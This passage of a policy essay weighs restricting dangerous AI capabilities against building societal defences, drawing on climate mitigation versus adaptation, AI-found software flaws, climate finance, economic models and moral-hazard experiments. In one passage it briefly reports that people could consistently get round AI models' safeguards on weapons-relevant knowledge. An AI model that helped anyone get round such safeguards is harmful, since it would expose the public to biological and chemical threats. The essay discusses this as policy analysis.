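| Calif builds PHP exploits with AI | Hazard and vulnerability | Higher hazard if the exploits leak, lower vulnerability because maintainers act |
| Calif and Trail of Bits keep their exploits private | Hazard | Lower until others build their own |
| People reveal the PHP flaws early | Hazard | Higher, because attackers can start sooner |
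| Owners take websites offline or block uploads | Exposure | Lower until they restore normal service |
| Administrators install the PHP fixes | Vulnerability | Lower for as long as the fix stays in place |
| CISA gives federal agencies a deadline for patching | Vulnerability | Lower sooner than it would otherwise be |
| Attackers leave hidden access on firewalls | Vulnerability | Higher, even after an update |
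| The PHP Foundation asks companies for money | Vulnerability | Lower if the money pays for repairs |
| Claude writes proofs for 123 libraries | Vulnerability | Lower for as long as the proofs match the code |

Most of the reductions in hazard and exposure were temporary, while those in vulnerability could last. The temporary ones can be just as important. An administrator who took a site offline for three hours and patched it in that time needed both measures, and the same applies to restricting a model while defenders fix software flaws.

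### Did the head start make a difference?

The record supports the modest claim that restricted access let defenders find thousands of flaws before the public could use the same model. It also shows that more money for fixing flaws would help. If funders paid for 50 engineers who each fixed ten flaws a month, the engineers could clear the 2,096 unfixed flaws in VulnCheck's count in a little over four months. Without them, another month of restriction would lead to about 35 more fixes, and at that rate clearing the backlog would take five years.

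Nobody can tell from the record how many attacks the restriction prevented, because that depends on what criminals would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Epoch AI mentions that sceptics have made a partial comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it does not show that an open release would have been safe. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be well ahead at building exploits.

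Anthropic's staggered expansion might allow a better test. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that about 150 more organisations were due to join the first 50 in June. Researchers could compare how many serious flaws each group had left, and how many break-ins it suffered, before the second group caught up. The groups were not chosen at random, so researchers would have to allow for the first partners having larger security teams. They would also need data that the partners may not want to publish.

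### Who had to wait

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes Glasswing as a programme that gave "a few major technology companies" access to Mythos Preview. Starting with them was sensible, because a flaw that Microsoft or Apple fixes is fixed for anyone who installs the update, so a hospital could benefit from a safer version of Windows without having access to the model.

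But a hospital may also run old equipment and custom programs, which no large technology company will check. Organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which reduce the chance that someone steals or misuses the model but can also exclude the organisations with the weakest defences. A trusted team could scan those organisations' software and send them the results, so that they would not have to handle the model themselves.

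Many volunteers who maintain open-source software received reports of flaws whether or not they had access to the model, and then had to find time to fix them. Money to pay an engineer might help them more than early access.

### Why biology may be slower

Software companies can copy a fix to millions of computers within hours, but a new vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and be given to people one at a time. Toner's suggestions for biology include broad-spectrum antivirals, faster vaccine production, better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. A government could buy masks within a typical adaptation buffer, but it could hardly develop a universal flu vaccine in that time.

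Suppose a country needs 30 months to prepare vaccine factories for an engineered pandemic, and the buffer lasts six months. Attackers would then have the capability for 24 months before the factories were ready. Extending the buffer to 12 months would cut this gap to 18 months, while keeping the six-month buffer but building the factories in 20 months would cut it to 14. Half-finished factories may protect nobody, whereas patching computers brings some benefit from the first week.

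Reducing exposure is also harder. The biological equivalent of taking a website offline is keeping people apart, which means closing schools and workplaces, possibly for months. Screening DNA orders can help earlier, but it doesn't protect people once a virus is spreading.

The time to prepare may be running out. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that people could consistently get round the models' safeguards. Defences are slower in biology than in software, which is a reason to restrict such capabilities for longer than hacking tools, but a longer restriction has to cover more developers as costs fall.

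## How did climate policy balance cutting emissions against adapting?

Climate negotiators have argued for more than thirty years about how to divide effort between reducing a hazard and preparing for it. Cutting emissions reduces the hazard by slowing the warming that makes many heatwaves, floods and storms worse. Adaptation leaves the warming unchanged and reduces exposure or vulnerability, for example by moving homes away from the coast or opening cool rooms during a heatwave. In the 1990s governments put most of their effort into cutting emissions, and many environmentalists thought that even discussing adaptation was a mistake.

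### The 1992 convention

Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and still meet under it every year. Its objective, set out in Article 2, is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. Adaptation appears in that article only in the provision that stabilisation should happen soon enough for ecosystems to "adapt naturally".

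Article 4 of the UN climate convention requires every country to prepare programmes for both cutting emissions and adapting. Rich countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. They promised to "assist the developing country parties that are particularly vulnerable" with the costs of adapting, but named no amount or date. Undark's *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming* (2022) quotes the social scientist Lisa Schipper, who attended many of the early negotiations and recalls that rich countries avoided discussing adaptation because they feared being held liable.

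The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 tilted policy further towards cutting emissions. It gave industrialised countries binding emission targets, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, but set no comparable targets for adaptation. Negotiators later created an Adaptation Fund, but most of its early income was to come from a 2% levy on credits that companies earned by cutting emissions in developing countries. The fund's income collapsed along with the price of those credits around 2012.

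### Why adaptation was suspect

Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness" in 1992. According to Green European Journal, people often dismissed it as defeatist, because adapting seemed like admitting that emission cuts might fail. They had some reason to distrust it, since some opponents of emission cuts argued that societies should adapt instead.

Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) argued in *Climate change 2007*, a Nature commentary, that this taboo could no longer hold. Emission cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, so some warming was unavoidable. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as rapid population growth along coasts. Developing countries, which were likely to suffer most, had already called for more attention to adaptation in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

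The UN climate convention defines climate change as only the change that human activity causes. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining “climate change”*, argued that this definition creates a bias against adaptation by making it look like a cost of failing to cut emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries would help pay only for the extra adaptation that emissions made necessary, and could in principle avoid even that by cutting emissions further. A policy could therefore count as a success while flood losses kept rising for reasons unrelated to emissions.

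In the Philippines, an official who looked only at emissions would have missed the cheapest remedy for rising water, which was to pump less groundwater. The sea there was rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than 10. If the land sinks by 5 centimetres a year and the sea rises by 3 millimetres, the water gains 53 centimetres on the land in a decade, 50 of them from the pumping.

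Pielke and colleagues also cite a projection in which the number of people at risk from malaria would double by 2080 without climate change, while climate change would add at most 7%. The projection is weaker evidence because it counts people who live where malaria could spread, so it partly reflects population growth. Their argument also applies better to some losses than to others. Better drainage protects a city whatever causes the flood, but local measures can do little for a coral reef when the sea gets too hot.

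The taboo on adaptation was already fading by 2008, when Al Gore told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind because poor countries needed help. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) welcomed the change but predicted that adaptation would remain "a poorly funded niche topic" as long as governments tied its funding to emissions rather than to development.

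### Paris and the loss and damage fund

In Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries gave adaptation its own goal of "enhancing adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability". They also recognised that larger emission cuts can reduce the need for further adaptation. Article 9 states that climate finance should aim for a balance between adaptation and emission cuts, but does not define "balance".

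The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, so anyone with a global temperature record can check progress. Adaptation has no comparable single measure. Countries did not settle on a set of 59 adaptation indicators until the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, and governments are now testing them at their own discretion. Delegates at the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, approved further work on the indicators, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

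Article 8 covers "loss and damage", the harm that remains when countries have neither prevented a climate impact nor adapted to it. Under the decision that accompanied the agreement, this article provides no basis for liability or compensation, which had worried rich countries since the early talks. Hong (2026) traces how slowly the institutions followed in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, published by the advocacy group Third World Network. In 2013, governments began setting up a body to study the problem, and in 2019 they began setting up a network for technical help. Between 2021 and 2023, they agreed to create a fund, which invited its first proposals only in 2025.

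The fund is small compared with the losses. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), a $20 million claim from Nepal covered just 0.7% of the country's flood costs, which implies total costs of almost $3 billion. A country in Nepal's position has to find nearly all the money elsewhere, often from the same budget that should pay for future flood defences.

### Promises of money, 2024 to 2026

In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. At the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, Azerbaijan, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, from a wider range of sources. This goal covers both emission cuts and adaptation (MyJoyOnline), but governments set no separate amount for adaptation. They also agreed to try to at least triple yearly payments from the UN's main climate funds from their 2022 level by 2030 (Climate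 Funds Update, 2026).

Adaptation got its own target in 2021, when governments meeting in Glasgow urged rich countries to at least double their adaptation finance from 2019 levels by 2025. In Belém they called for efforts to at least triple it by 2035, but did not specify the starting amount. Tripling the UN Environment Programme's lower estimate for 2024, $28.2 billion, would give about $85 billion, while tripling the $40 billion that the UN treats as the Glasgow target would give $120 billion.

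Developing countries tried to settle the balance between cutting emissions and adapting at the conference in Antalya. Their main negotiating group said they could not plan against a goal "without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking" (Hong, 2026, *Parties clash over adaptation finance*). Developed countries proposed having no text on adaptation finance. The conference ended on 22 November without a decision on a proposed $120 billion target.

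The overall political agreement collapsed too, and observers disagree about who was to blame. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), also from Third World Network, blames the EU for insisting that the text address fossil fuels, and says that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. In both accounts, negotiators had combined emission cuts and adaptation money in one deal, so a dispute over one could hold up the other.

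### Where the money goes

Global figures give a very different impression of the balance between cutting emissions and adapting than figures for aid to developing countries. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tracked public and private spending worldwide, including what countries and households spend at home. The OECD tracks what developed countries provide to developing ones and the private investment this money attracts. The table compares the two for 2024, using the OECD total that Down To Earth reports.

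| Purpose | Worldwide | From developed to developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | $1,907 billion | $86.9 billion |
| Adaptation | $64 billion | About $35 billion |
| Both | $36 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Total | About $2,007 billion | $136.7 billion |
| Adaptation's share | About 3% | About 25% |

Adaptation's worldwide share is so low partly because projects that cut emissions often produce something people will buy. A household that buys an electric car gets a car, and a company that builds a solar farm can charge for the electricity, whereas a flood barrier protects everyone behind it, including those who refuse to pay. Private investors provided only $3.8 billion of the adaptation finance that Abraham and colleagues found, while the state-owned China Development Bank alone provided about $10 billion.

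Accounting also exaggerates the difference between spending on cutting emissions and spending on adaptation. If a public lender finances a $100 million hospital that includes $5 million of flood protection, it typically reports $5 million of adaptation finance. For a $100 million solar farm, it usually reports the full amount as finance for cutting emissions. Many companies also record adaptation as ordinary maintenance or don't report it at all. Adaptation's true worldwide share is therefore probably higher than 3%, though nobody knows by how much.

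Among developing countries, adaptation's share rose from 17% in 2016 to 34% in 2020, then fell to around 25% in 2023 and 2024, partly because of a few very large projects that cut emissions. The share is 46% for the least developed countries and small island states, which makes sense because they produce few emissions to cut.

UNEP's 2026 Adaptation Gap Report, *Ready? Not*, estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to allAfrica (2026). International public finance for adaptation reached between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of that, and had grown by only $1 billion in a year. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) adds that meeting the tripling goal would cover 20–29% of the need after inflation. The $305 billion excludes private companies' needs, which could double it.

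Estimates of how much money adaptation needs are uncertain. A year earlier, Watkiss, Butera and colleagues (2025), in *UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report 2025*, had estimated the need at $310 billion from cost models and $365 billion from countries' own plans. But even if the true need were half of UNEP's estimate, current funding would cover only about a fifth of it. If rich countries met the $300 billion goal set in Baku and spent all the money on adaptation, it would still fall slightly short.

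Developed countries also pay less climate finance than they promise. Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026), in *The Climate Finance Files*, matched commitments to payments and found that these countries paid $60.4 billion in 2024, compared with the $101.6 billion of public climate finance in official statistics. Development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest yearly fall on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that public climate finance pledges to developing countries fell by more than 70% in 2026.

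Some countries cannot easily spend the funding available to them. By October 2026, 81 developing countries had submitted national adaptation plans, but many struggled to turn them into projects that a funder would approve. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) attributes this to slow approvals and to how few organisations the funds have authorised to handle their money.

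### Adaptation as a separate choice

Many economists have used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, to try to work out what the balance should be. In DICE, a single decision-maker chooses how far to cut emissions. Its damage figures combined the cost of adapting with the damage that remained, on the assumption that people would adapt sensibly. In 2009, Kelly de Bruin, Rob Dellink and Richard Tol separated the two in a version called AD-DICE, in which the decision-maker also chooses how much to adapt in each ten-year period.

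In simplified form, the loss from climate change in any period is:

Loss = G × (1 − P) + C(P)

G is the damage that would occur if nobody adapted, and it depends on how much the world has warmed. P is the share of that damage that adaptation prevents, and C(P) is the cost of that protection. The cost rises faster than the protection because people take the cheapest measures first. Moving a hospital's generator out of the basement costs little, while protecting every building on a flood plain may cost more than the buildings are worth.

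Cutting emissions can reduce how much adaptation is worth buying. Suppose, as an invented example in today's money, that climate damage without adaptation would be $100 billion, and that preventing a share P of the damage costs $200 billion × P². Protection is then worth buying until it prevents 25% of the damage, at a cost of $12.5 billion. If emission cuts costing $20 billion reduced the original damage to $60 billion, protection would be worth buying only until it prevented 15% of that damage.

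| Policy | Remaining damage | Cost of adapting | Cost of cutting emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |
| Adapt only | $75 billion | $12.5 billion | $0 | $87.5 billion |
| Cut emissions only | $60 billion | $0 | $20 billion | $80 billion |
| Both | $51 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | $75.5 billion |

Cutting emissions and adapting are partial substitutes, so each saves less when combined with the other. The emission cuts save $40 billion if nobody adapts but $32 billion if people do. Adaptation saves $12.5 billion without the cuts and $4.5 billion after them.

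Combining emission cuts with adaptation is still the cheapest policy in the example. If emission cuts cost $35 billion, adapting alone would be cheaper, at $87.5 billion against $90.5 billion for both. But governments can choose how far to cut, and the first cuts are usually cheap, as when a factory stops wasting fuel. In models that allow for this, the best policy almost always includes some emission cuts and some adaptation.

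### When each one pays

De Bruin and colleagues found that adaptation prevents most of the avoidable damage in the early decades, while emission cuts do so later. A cool room helps in the summer it opens, but an emission cut today makes little difference to next year's heatwave and a larger difference to those of 2080, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long.

Francesco Bosello, Carlo Carraro and Enrica De Cian reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2010. In their multi-region model of the world, emission cuts should start immediately and adaptation somewhat later, with most of the adaptation spending in the second half of the century. They also distinguished three kinds of adaptation: works such as sea walls, which take years to build and then last; measures that respond to damage as it occurs; and research that makes later protection cheaper.

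The two results are compatible, because one is about when benefits arrive and the other is about when to spend. Emission cuts have to start decades before they bring benefits. Adaptation helps sooner, but there is less to protect against while the warming is small, so a planner can delay much of the spending. Bosello and colleagues also found that most of the cost of adapting would fall on developing countries, which a model with a single world economy cannot show.

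### What drives the models' answers

The balance between cutting emissions and adapting depends heavily on the discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future losses. At 5% a year, preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $7.6 billion today. At 1.5% it is worth about $226 billion, 30 times as much. A high rate therefore favours adaptation, whose benefits come sooner. Bosello and colleagues found that adaptation was clearly preferable with a high discount rate and a low chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives more weight to later generations, or who fears the sudden collapse of an ice sheet, would cut emissions further.

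The models also assume that one planner chooses for everyone. A real government receives most of the benefit of its own sea walls but shares the benefit of its emission cuts with the whole world. Suppose a country suffers 2% of global climate damage. A $1 billion emission cut that prevents $5 billion of damage worldwide saves that country only $100 million, while $1 billion of flood defences might save it $2 billion. Countries acting alone will therefore adapt and neglect emissions. This is a good argument for the convention's early emphasis on emission cuts, but it does not justify neglecting countries too poor to build the defences.

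Other assumptions may make adaptation look better than it is. AD-DICE assumes that people adapt as well as their money allows, with no corruption, delay or bad forecasts. It also assumes that protection bought in one decade works only in that decade, which suits air conditioning better than a harbour wall. Damage in the model rises smoothly with temperature, and the cost estimates rest on a small number of studies. The IPCC (2007) judged research on what adaptation could achieve to be less developed than research on emission cuts, with answers that were "often place-specific". Forecasts for particular regions are also poor, so nobody can be sure that adapting will be cheaper than cutting emissions, which is a reason to do some of both.

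### Storms, heat and floods

Bangladesh is perhaps the best-known example of successful adaptation. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there, and one of comparable strength in 2007 killed roughly 4,000, although the population had about doubled. Between the two storms, the country built shelters and coastal embankments and trained volunteers to carry warnings from house to house. The comparison is rough because storms differ in where they strike and at what tide, but such differences are unlikely to explain most of the drop in deaths.

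Heat plans have also saved many lives. After a heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France in August 2003, the government introduced a warning system and asked local authorities to check on isolated elderly people. Anne Fouillet and colleagues used the earlier relationship between temperature and deaths to estimate that another heatwave, in July 2006, would kill about 6,450 people. About 2,065 died. The researchers could not separate the plan's effect from that of the greater public awareness produced by the 2003 heatwave.

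Adaptation of this kind prevents some deaths but not all. Elisa Gallo and colleagues estimated that heat killed more than 47,000 people in Europe in 2023, and that the toll would have been 80% higher if Europeans had been as vulnerable to heat as they were at the start of the century.

Flood defences are easier to value in money. Climate Adaptation Platform's *Adaptation Gap Report Sees Finance Gap in Developing Countries* cites a UNEP estimate that each dollar spent on coastal protection prevents $14 of damage. The return probably varies widely, since a wall around a port protects far more property than the same length of wall beside farmland. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US government rebuilt the city's defences for about $14.5 billion, and the main system held when Hurricane Ida struck in 2021. But the city lost power, and heat killed several residents during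 the outage.

Some measures reduce both the hazard and the harm. The World Health Organization estimates that six climate and health measures could save 1.6 million lives a year, Global Issues reports. Making fossil fuel prices reflect the damage to health would save three-quarters of those lives by cleaning the air, and it would also cut emissions. Measures such as heat warnings and more resilient water supplies would save the other 400,000. Officials who had to classify each measure as reducing either the hazard or the harm could easily undervalue fuel pricing.

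### Hard and soft limits

The IPCC distinguishes two kinds of limit to adaptation. People could overcome a soft limit with money, technology or better institutions that they do not yet have. For example, a village has reached a soft limit if a wall would let it survive higher tides but it cannot afford to build one. Much of the adaptation finance gap that UNEP estimates is money needed to overcome soft limits.

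A hard limit to adaptation is one that no available action can overcome. The IPCC expects 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C of warming and more than 99% at 2°C. It also warns that some small islands may run out of fresh water above 1.5°C. People who leave an island may be safe, but most would not call losing their country successful adaptation.

Hard limits to adaptation weaken the case for treating it as a substitute for cutting emissions. In the formula, more spending can always buy a little more protection. But once a reef is beyond help, its P stays at zero, and only lower emissions could have saved it. The fishing communities that depend on the reef may still be able to adapt if someone helps them find other work.

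### Levees that attract people

In the 1940s, the geographer Gilbert White described how levees drew people onto flood plains in the United States, which researchers now call the levee effect. Because levees stop small floods, residents may also forget how to prepare for a flood too large for the levee to hold.

Suppose a river floods 1,000 houses once every ten years on average, or 100 houses a year. A new levee reduces the chance of a flood to 1 in 100 a year, but the number of houses behind it grows to 5,000. The average falls to 50 houses a year, so the levee still helps, but each flood now hits five times as many houses. If climate change later doubles the chance of a flood to 1 in 50, the average returns to 100 houses a year, the same as before the levee.

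In 2020, Md Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues found evidence of this beside the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where neighbouring areas have had different levels of flood protection since the 1960s. Population had grown faster in the better-protected areas, and the death rate in the 2017 floods was higher there. The study compared only four areas, which may have differed in other ways, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

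Planners can limit the effect by restricting building behind the levee or by deliberately not making it too strong. Pielke defended the second approach for New Orleans, arguing that the strongest possible defences would only encourage more development in a vulnerable place. He also acknowledged strong cultural reasons for protecting the city, and treated the height of a sea wall as a political question with no correct answer. Building restrictions are usually fairer, since a weaker wall leaves existing residents at risk to discourage new ones.

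### Balance and timing in the record

Neglecting adaptation did not produce deep emission cuts. Yearly fossil-fuel carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2023. Climate Solutions News reports that countries' current pledges would reduce global greenhouse gas emissions by about 6% between 2019 and 2035, or 9% if countries kept every promise, which is far less than the Paris goals require. Emissions might have risen even faster if governments had talked more about adapting. But the delay in adapting hurt people in poor countries, who faced unavoidable warming with less protection than they could have had.

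The record doesn't support any fixed ratio between cutting emissions and adapting. The UN's Green Climate Fund aims for an even split, which is easy to check and protects adaptation from neglect. The economic models instead imply that funders should keep moving money towards whichever measure prevents more harm per extra dollar. That could mean spending mostly on emission cuts in China and mostly on adaptation in Bangladesh.

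Emissions cuts and adaptation both needed to start earlier than they did. Each year of emissions adds to warming that will last for centuries, and later cuts cannot undo that warming. Adaptation works faster once it is in place, but large projects take a long time to complete. A North Sea flood killed 307 people in England in 1953, yet the Thames Barrier, which London needed to protect it from such floods, did not begin operating until 1982. A heat plan can be ready by the following summer. Governments that adapt only after the damage occurs can therefore still save many people from heat, but may be decades late in protecting them from floods.

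## Which climate lessons hold for AI?

Climate policy is an obvious precedent for AI because governments have spent three decades dividing their effort between reducing a hazard that people create and preparing for its effects. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues, compares restricting AI capabilities to cutting emissions, since both act on the source of the harm.

Novelli and colleagues, who applied the IPCC's components of risk to European AI law, see other similarities. In both fields, the size of a risk is hard to predict, several causes combine to produce it, and the harm depends heavily on who is affected. A chatbot's wrong answer about a drug may be harmless to a doctor and dangerous to a patient, just as the same heatwave kills more people in a city without cool rooms.

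These are good reasons to borrow climate researchers' methods, but weaker ones for borrowing their priorities. Bernardi and colleagues themselves consider the path from AI to harm much less direct and predictable than the path from emissions to harm. They also quote an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but that figure covers only finance for developing countries. The worldwide share is about 3%. Neither share resulted from a plan that AI officials could copy.

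### Restricting AI and cutting emissions

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from a Polish power station or an Indian cement works. Governments can therefore let companies look for the cheapest cuts. Suppose one factory can cut emissions for £20 a tonne and another for £80. If each has to cut one tonne, the total cost is £100. If the second instead pays the first to cut an extra tonne, the climate benefits just as much for £40.

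AI has no unit that would allow such a trade. A regulator could not let one company release a model that helps people make viruses because another had withdrawn a hacking tool. Regulators therefore have to restrict each dangerous capability separately, which is more expensive than running a carbon price. This is a reason to rely somewhat less on restriction than climate policy relied on emission cuts.

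Every tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, even if other countries do nothing, and the benefit lasts for centuries because the gas accumulates. But if nine AI developers keep their hacking models private and a tenth publishes an equally good one, criminals can use that one. Restrictions also lose their effect as other developers catch up, so partial restrictions deserve less effort than partial emission cuts unless defenders can use the delay. In both cases, there is reason to act early at the source, because nobody can recall published model weights or cheaply recover carbon dioxide from the air.

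The small number of frontier developers is a reason to put more weight on restriction. Almost everyone on Earth causes some emissions, whereas a government can easily contact most frontier developers. In this respect AI is more like the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which a fairly small number of chemical companies made. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out those gases, to clear scientific agreement about the danger, available substitutes and financial help for developing countries. Only the financial help would be easy to copy for AI, because experts still disagree about the largest dangers and no harmless substitute can do everything a general-purpose model does.

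Many more companies are also involved after training because, as Simons and colleagues point out, turning a model into a working agent does not require a huge training run. A government that supervised only frontier developers would miss decisions such as whether an agent may send payments without asking anyone.

Restricting AI can also take tools away from defenders, so exemptions for trusted defenders matter. Cutting emissions rarely has this drawback, since burning less coal does not weaken a sea wall.

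Relying on AI for defence can also make the threat worse. *Power Couple?* (2026) models the use of AI to adapt to climate change and finds that worse climate damage can increase demand for AI, and so for electricity, which raises emissions unless the extra electricity is carbon-free. Cyberdefence could create a similar loop. If banks spend heavily on AI to protect themselves, their money helps developers build more capable models, which criminals may later obtain.

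### Defending against AI and adapting to warming

Unlike storms, criminals look for weak defences. A flood barrier may push some water onto neighbouring areas, but it doesn't redirect the storm to the town with the lowest wall. Criminals' search for weak targets is a reason to give many organisations basic protection rather than give a few excellent protection. But the threat of prison can deter criminals.

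A sea wall in Rotterdam does not protect Dhaka, but a repair to widely used software can protect anyone who installs it. This makes some AI adaptation unusually good value, but also hard to fund. If a repair costs £100,000 and saves a million website owners £1 each, it is worth ten times its cost, but no single owner would pay for it. Repairs to shared software therefore have the same funding problem as emission cuts, and a stronger claim to international money than most sea walls.

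AI changes faster than the climate, so spending on adaptation needs to start earlier. Climate planners can put off some adaptation until the damage grows, but a new AI hacking ability can spread to criminals within a year, so hospitals can't wait as long to strengthen their defences.

The shorter timescale also makes the discount rate less important. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1.5% makes preventing a climate loss a century away worth 30 times as much, but raises the value of preventing an AI loss five years away by only about 18%. Economists who prefer climate adaptation because emission cuts take so long to reduce harm cannot use that argument against AI restrictions, which can reduce harm almost immediately. For harms such as extinction, however, the value given to later generations still matters a great deal.

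### Does learning about adaptation reduce support for emission cuts?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when something protects you from the consequences. A driver with good insurance may be less careful about locking the car. The taboo on discussing climate adaptation came partly from a fear of moral hazard, since people who felt prepared for warming might stop trying to prevent it. Similarly, voters who believe hospitals can withstand AI-assisted attacks might accept the release of more dangerous models.

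Hearing about flood shelters might instead make floods seem more real, and so increase support for cutting emissions. Psychologists call this effect risk salience. They call the opposite effect, which people feared, risk compensation.

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) tested both ideas with a news article about an irrigation technology. Different versions of the article presented the technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates who read the others, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, but neither experiment produced evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for emission cuts. However,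 supporting an irrigation subsidy is easier than accepting higher fuel prices, so the first result would have been weak evidence even if it had been replicated.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* (Urban, Vačkářová and Badura, 2020) reports five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries. They found no sign that thinking about adaptation made people less willing to cut emissions, and weak evidence that it made them more willing, probably because it made them worry more.

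The largest effect comes from a study of Norwegian vegetable and potato growers. In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) showed some of them a 90-second video about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One version presented cover crops as a way to adapt to climate change, and the other as a way to limit it. Among the 369 farmers who answered the main question, 75% of those who saw the adaptation video supported a national plan to cut farm emissions, compared with 66% of those who saw the other video and 54% of a control group that saw no video.

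The difference between the two videos was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that adaptation is the better message. Some of the gain over the control group may come from having just watched any video about climate change. The videos had no detectable effect on what farmers did. About half said they intended to plant cover crops that year, but only about 16% later applied for the subsidy, with almost no difference between the groups.

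Surveys show that people who support cutting emissions also tend to support adapting to climate change. *Hand in hand* (2015) found a strong association between the two in European samples of 616 and 309 people. Worry about the climate could explain this association, so the surveys cannot show whether support for one policy causes support for the other. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe*, which surveyed 27,910 people in nine countries, also found support for both aims, with slightly more for specific adaptation policies. Opinions of emission policies depended mostly on costs and political conflict, while opinions of adaptation policies depended mainly on whether people thought they would work. A politician who wanted to avoid conflict might therefore choose adaptation even if voters supported both.

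### What people do with their own money

The evidence for moral hazard is stronger when people pay for their own protection. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, had 7,504 students play a game in groups of four. Two players in each group began with 120 units of money and two with 80. A player could buy private protection for 60 units, or the group could pool 160 units to protect everyone. Anyone unprotected at the end lost all their remaining money.

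A group that bought only the shared protection would have kept 240 units. The average group kept 86, because many players bought private protection as well, or paid towards shared protection that the group never completed. Among the richer players, 62% bought private protection, compared with 32% of the poorer ones. The richer players also gave a smaller share of their money to the shared protection, and the poorer players were more than twice as likely to lose everything.

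Every group in the game could buy private protection, so the game does not show what would have happened without it. But Malthouse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with students in the Netherlands, in which private protection reduced support for shared protection. With AI, large banks might buy excellent defences and then lose interest in restricting hacking tools or in paying to repair the software that small hospitals use. This risk is smaller when the money goes to shared repairs, because the bank and the hospital get the same protection.

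Insurance can change behaviour too. VoxDev, a website about development economics, describes a field experiment by Gunnsteinsson (2020) in the Philippines, in which farmers lost 28% more of their harvest to pests and diseases on insured plots than on their own uninsured plots. They did not cut back on protecting the insured plots from typhoons and floods. This may be because farmers have more control over pests than over typhoons, so insurance gives them more reason to reduce their effort against pests.

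If that is right, moral hazard in AI should be greatest among those who control the danger. A hospital cannot decide whether a company releases a hacking model, but it can decide how often to test its backups. A fund that compensated hospitals for every attack might therefore make them less careful about backups. The company controls the release, and it would have less reason to delay if taxpayers covered all the damage. Familiar remedies include making hospitals pay part of each loss and charging developers for some of the cost of defence.

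### Moral hazard in AI policy

No known experiment tests whether learning about AI resilience changes support for restricting AI. The climate results suggest that a large drop in public support is unlikely, but opinions about AI may be less settled and so easier to change.

The nearest evidence is about competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired players and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps, but unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

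Players made unsafe choices about as often when the limit was 60% as when it was 90%. In the main analysis of 338 players, the opponent's last move had the strongest influence on their choices. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. If developers behave the same way, better public defences might not make them much more reckless, because they would already be paying more attention to their rivals than to the danger. But the setbacks in the game hurt the player who took the risk, while resilience mostly protects other people, so the experiment does not test moral hazard directly.

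Companies may matter more than voters here. Simons and colleagues observe that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to argue against regulation, and warn that this can make new AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. A company could argue this way even if no voter had changed their mind about restrictions.

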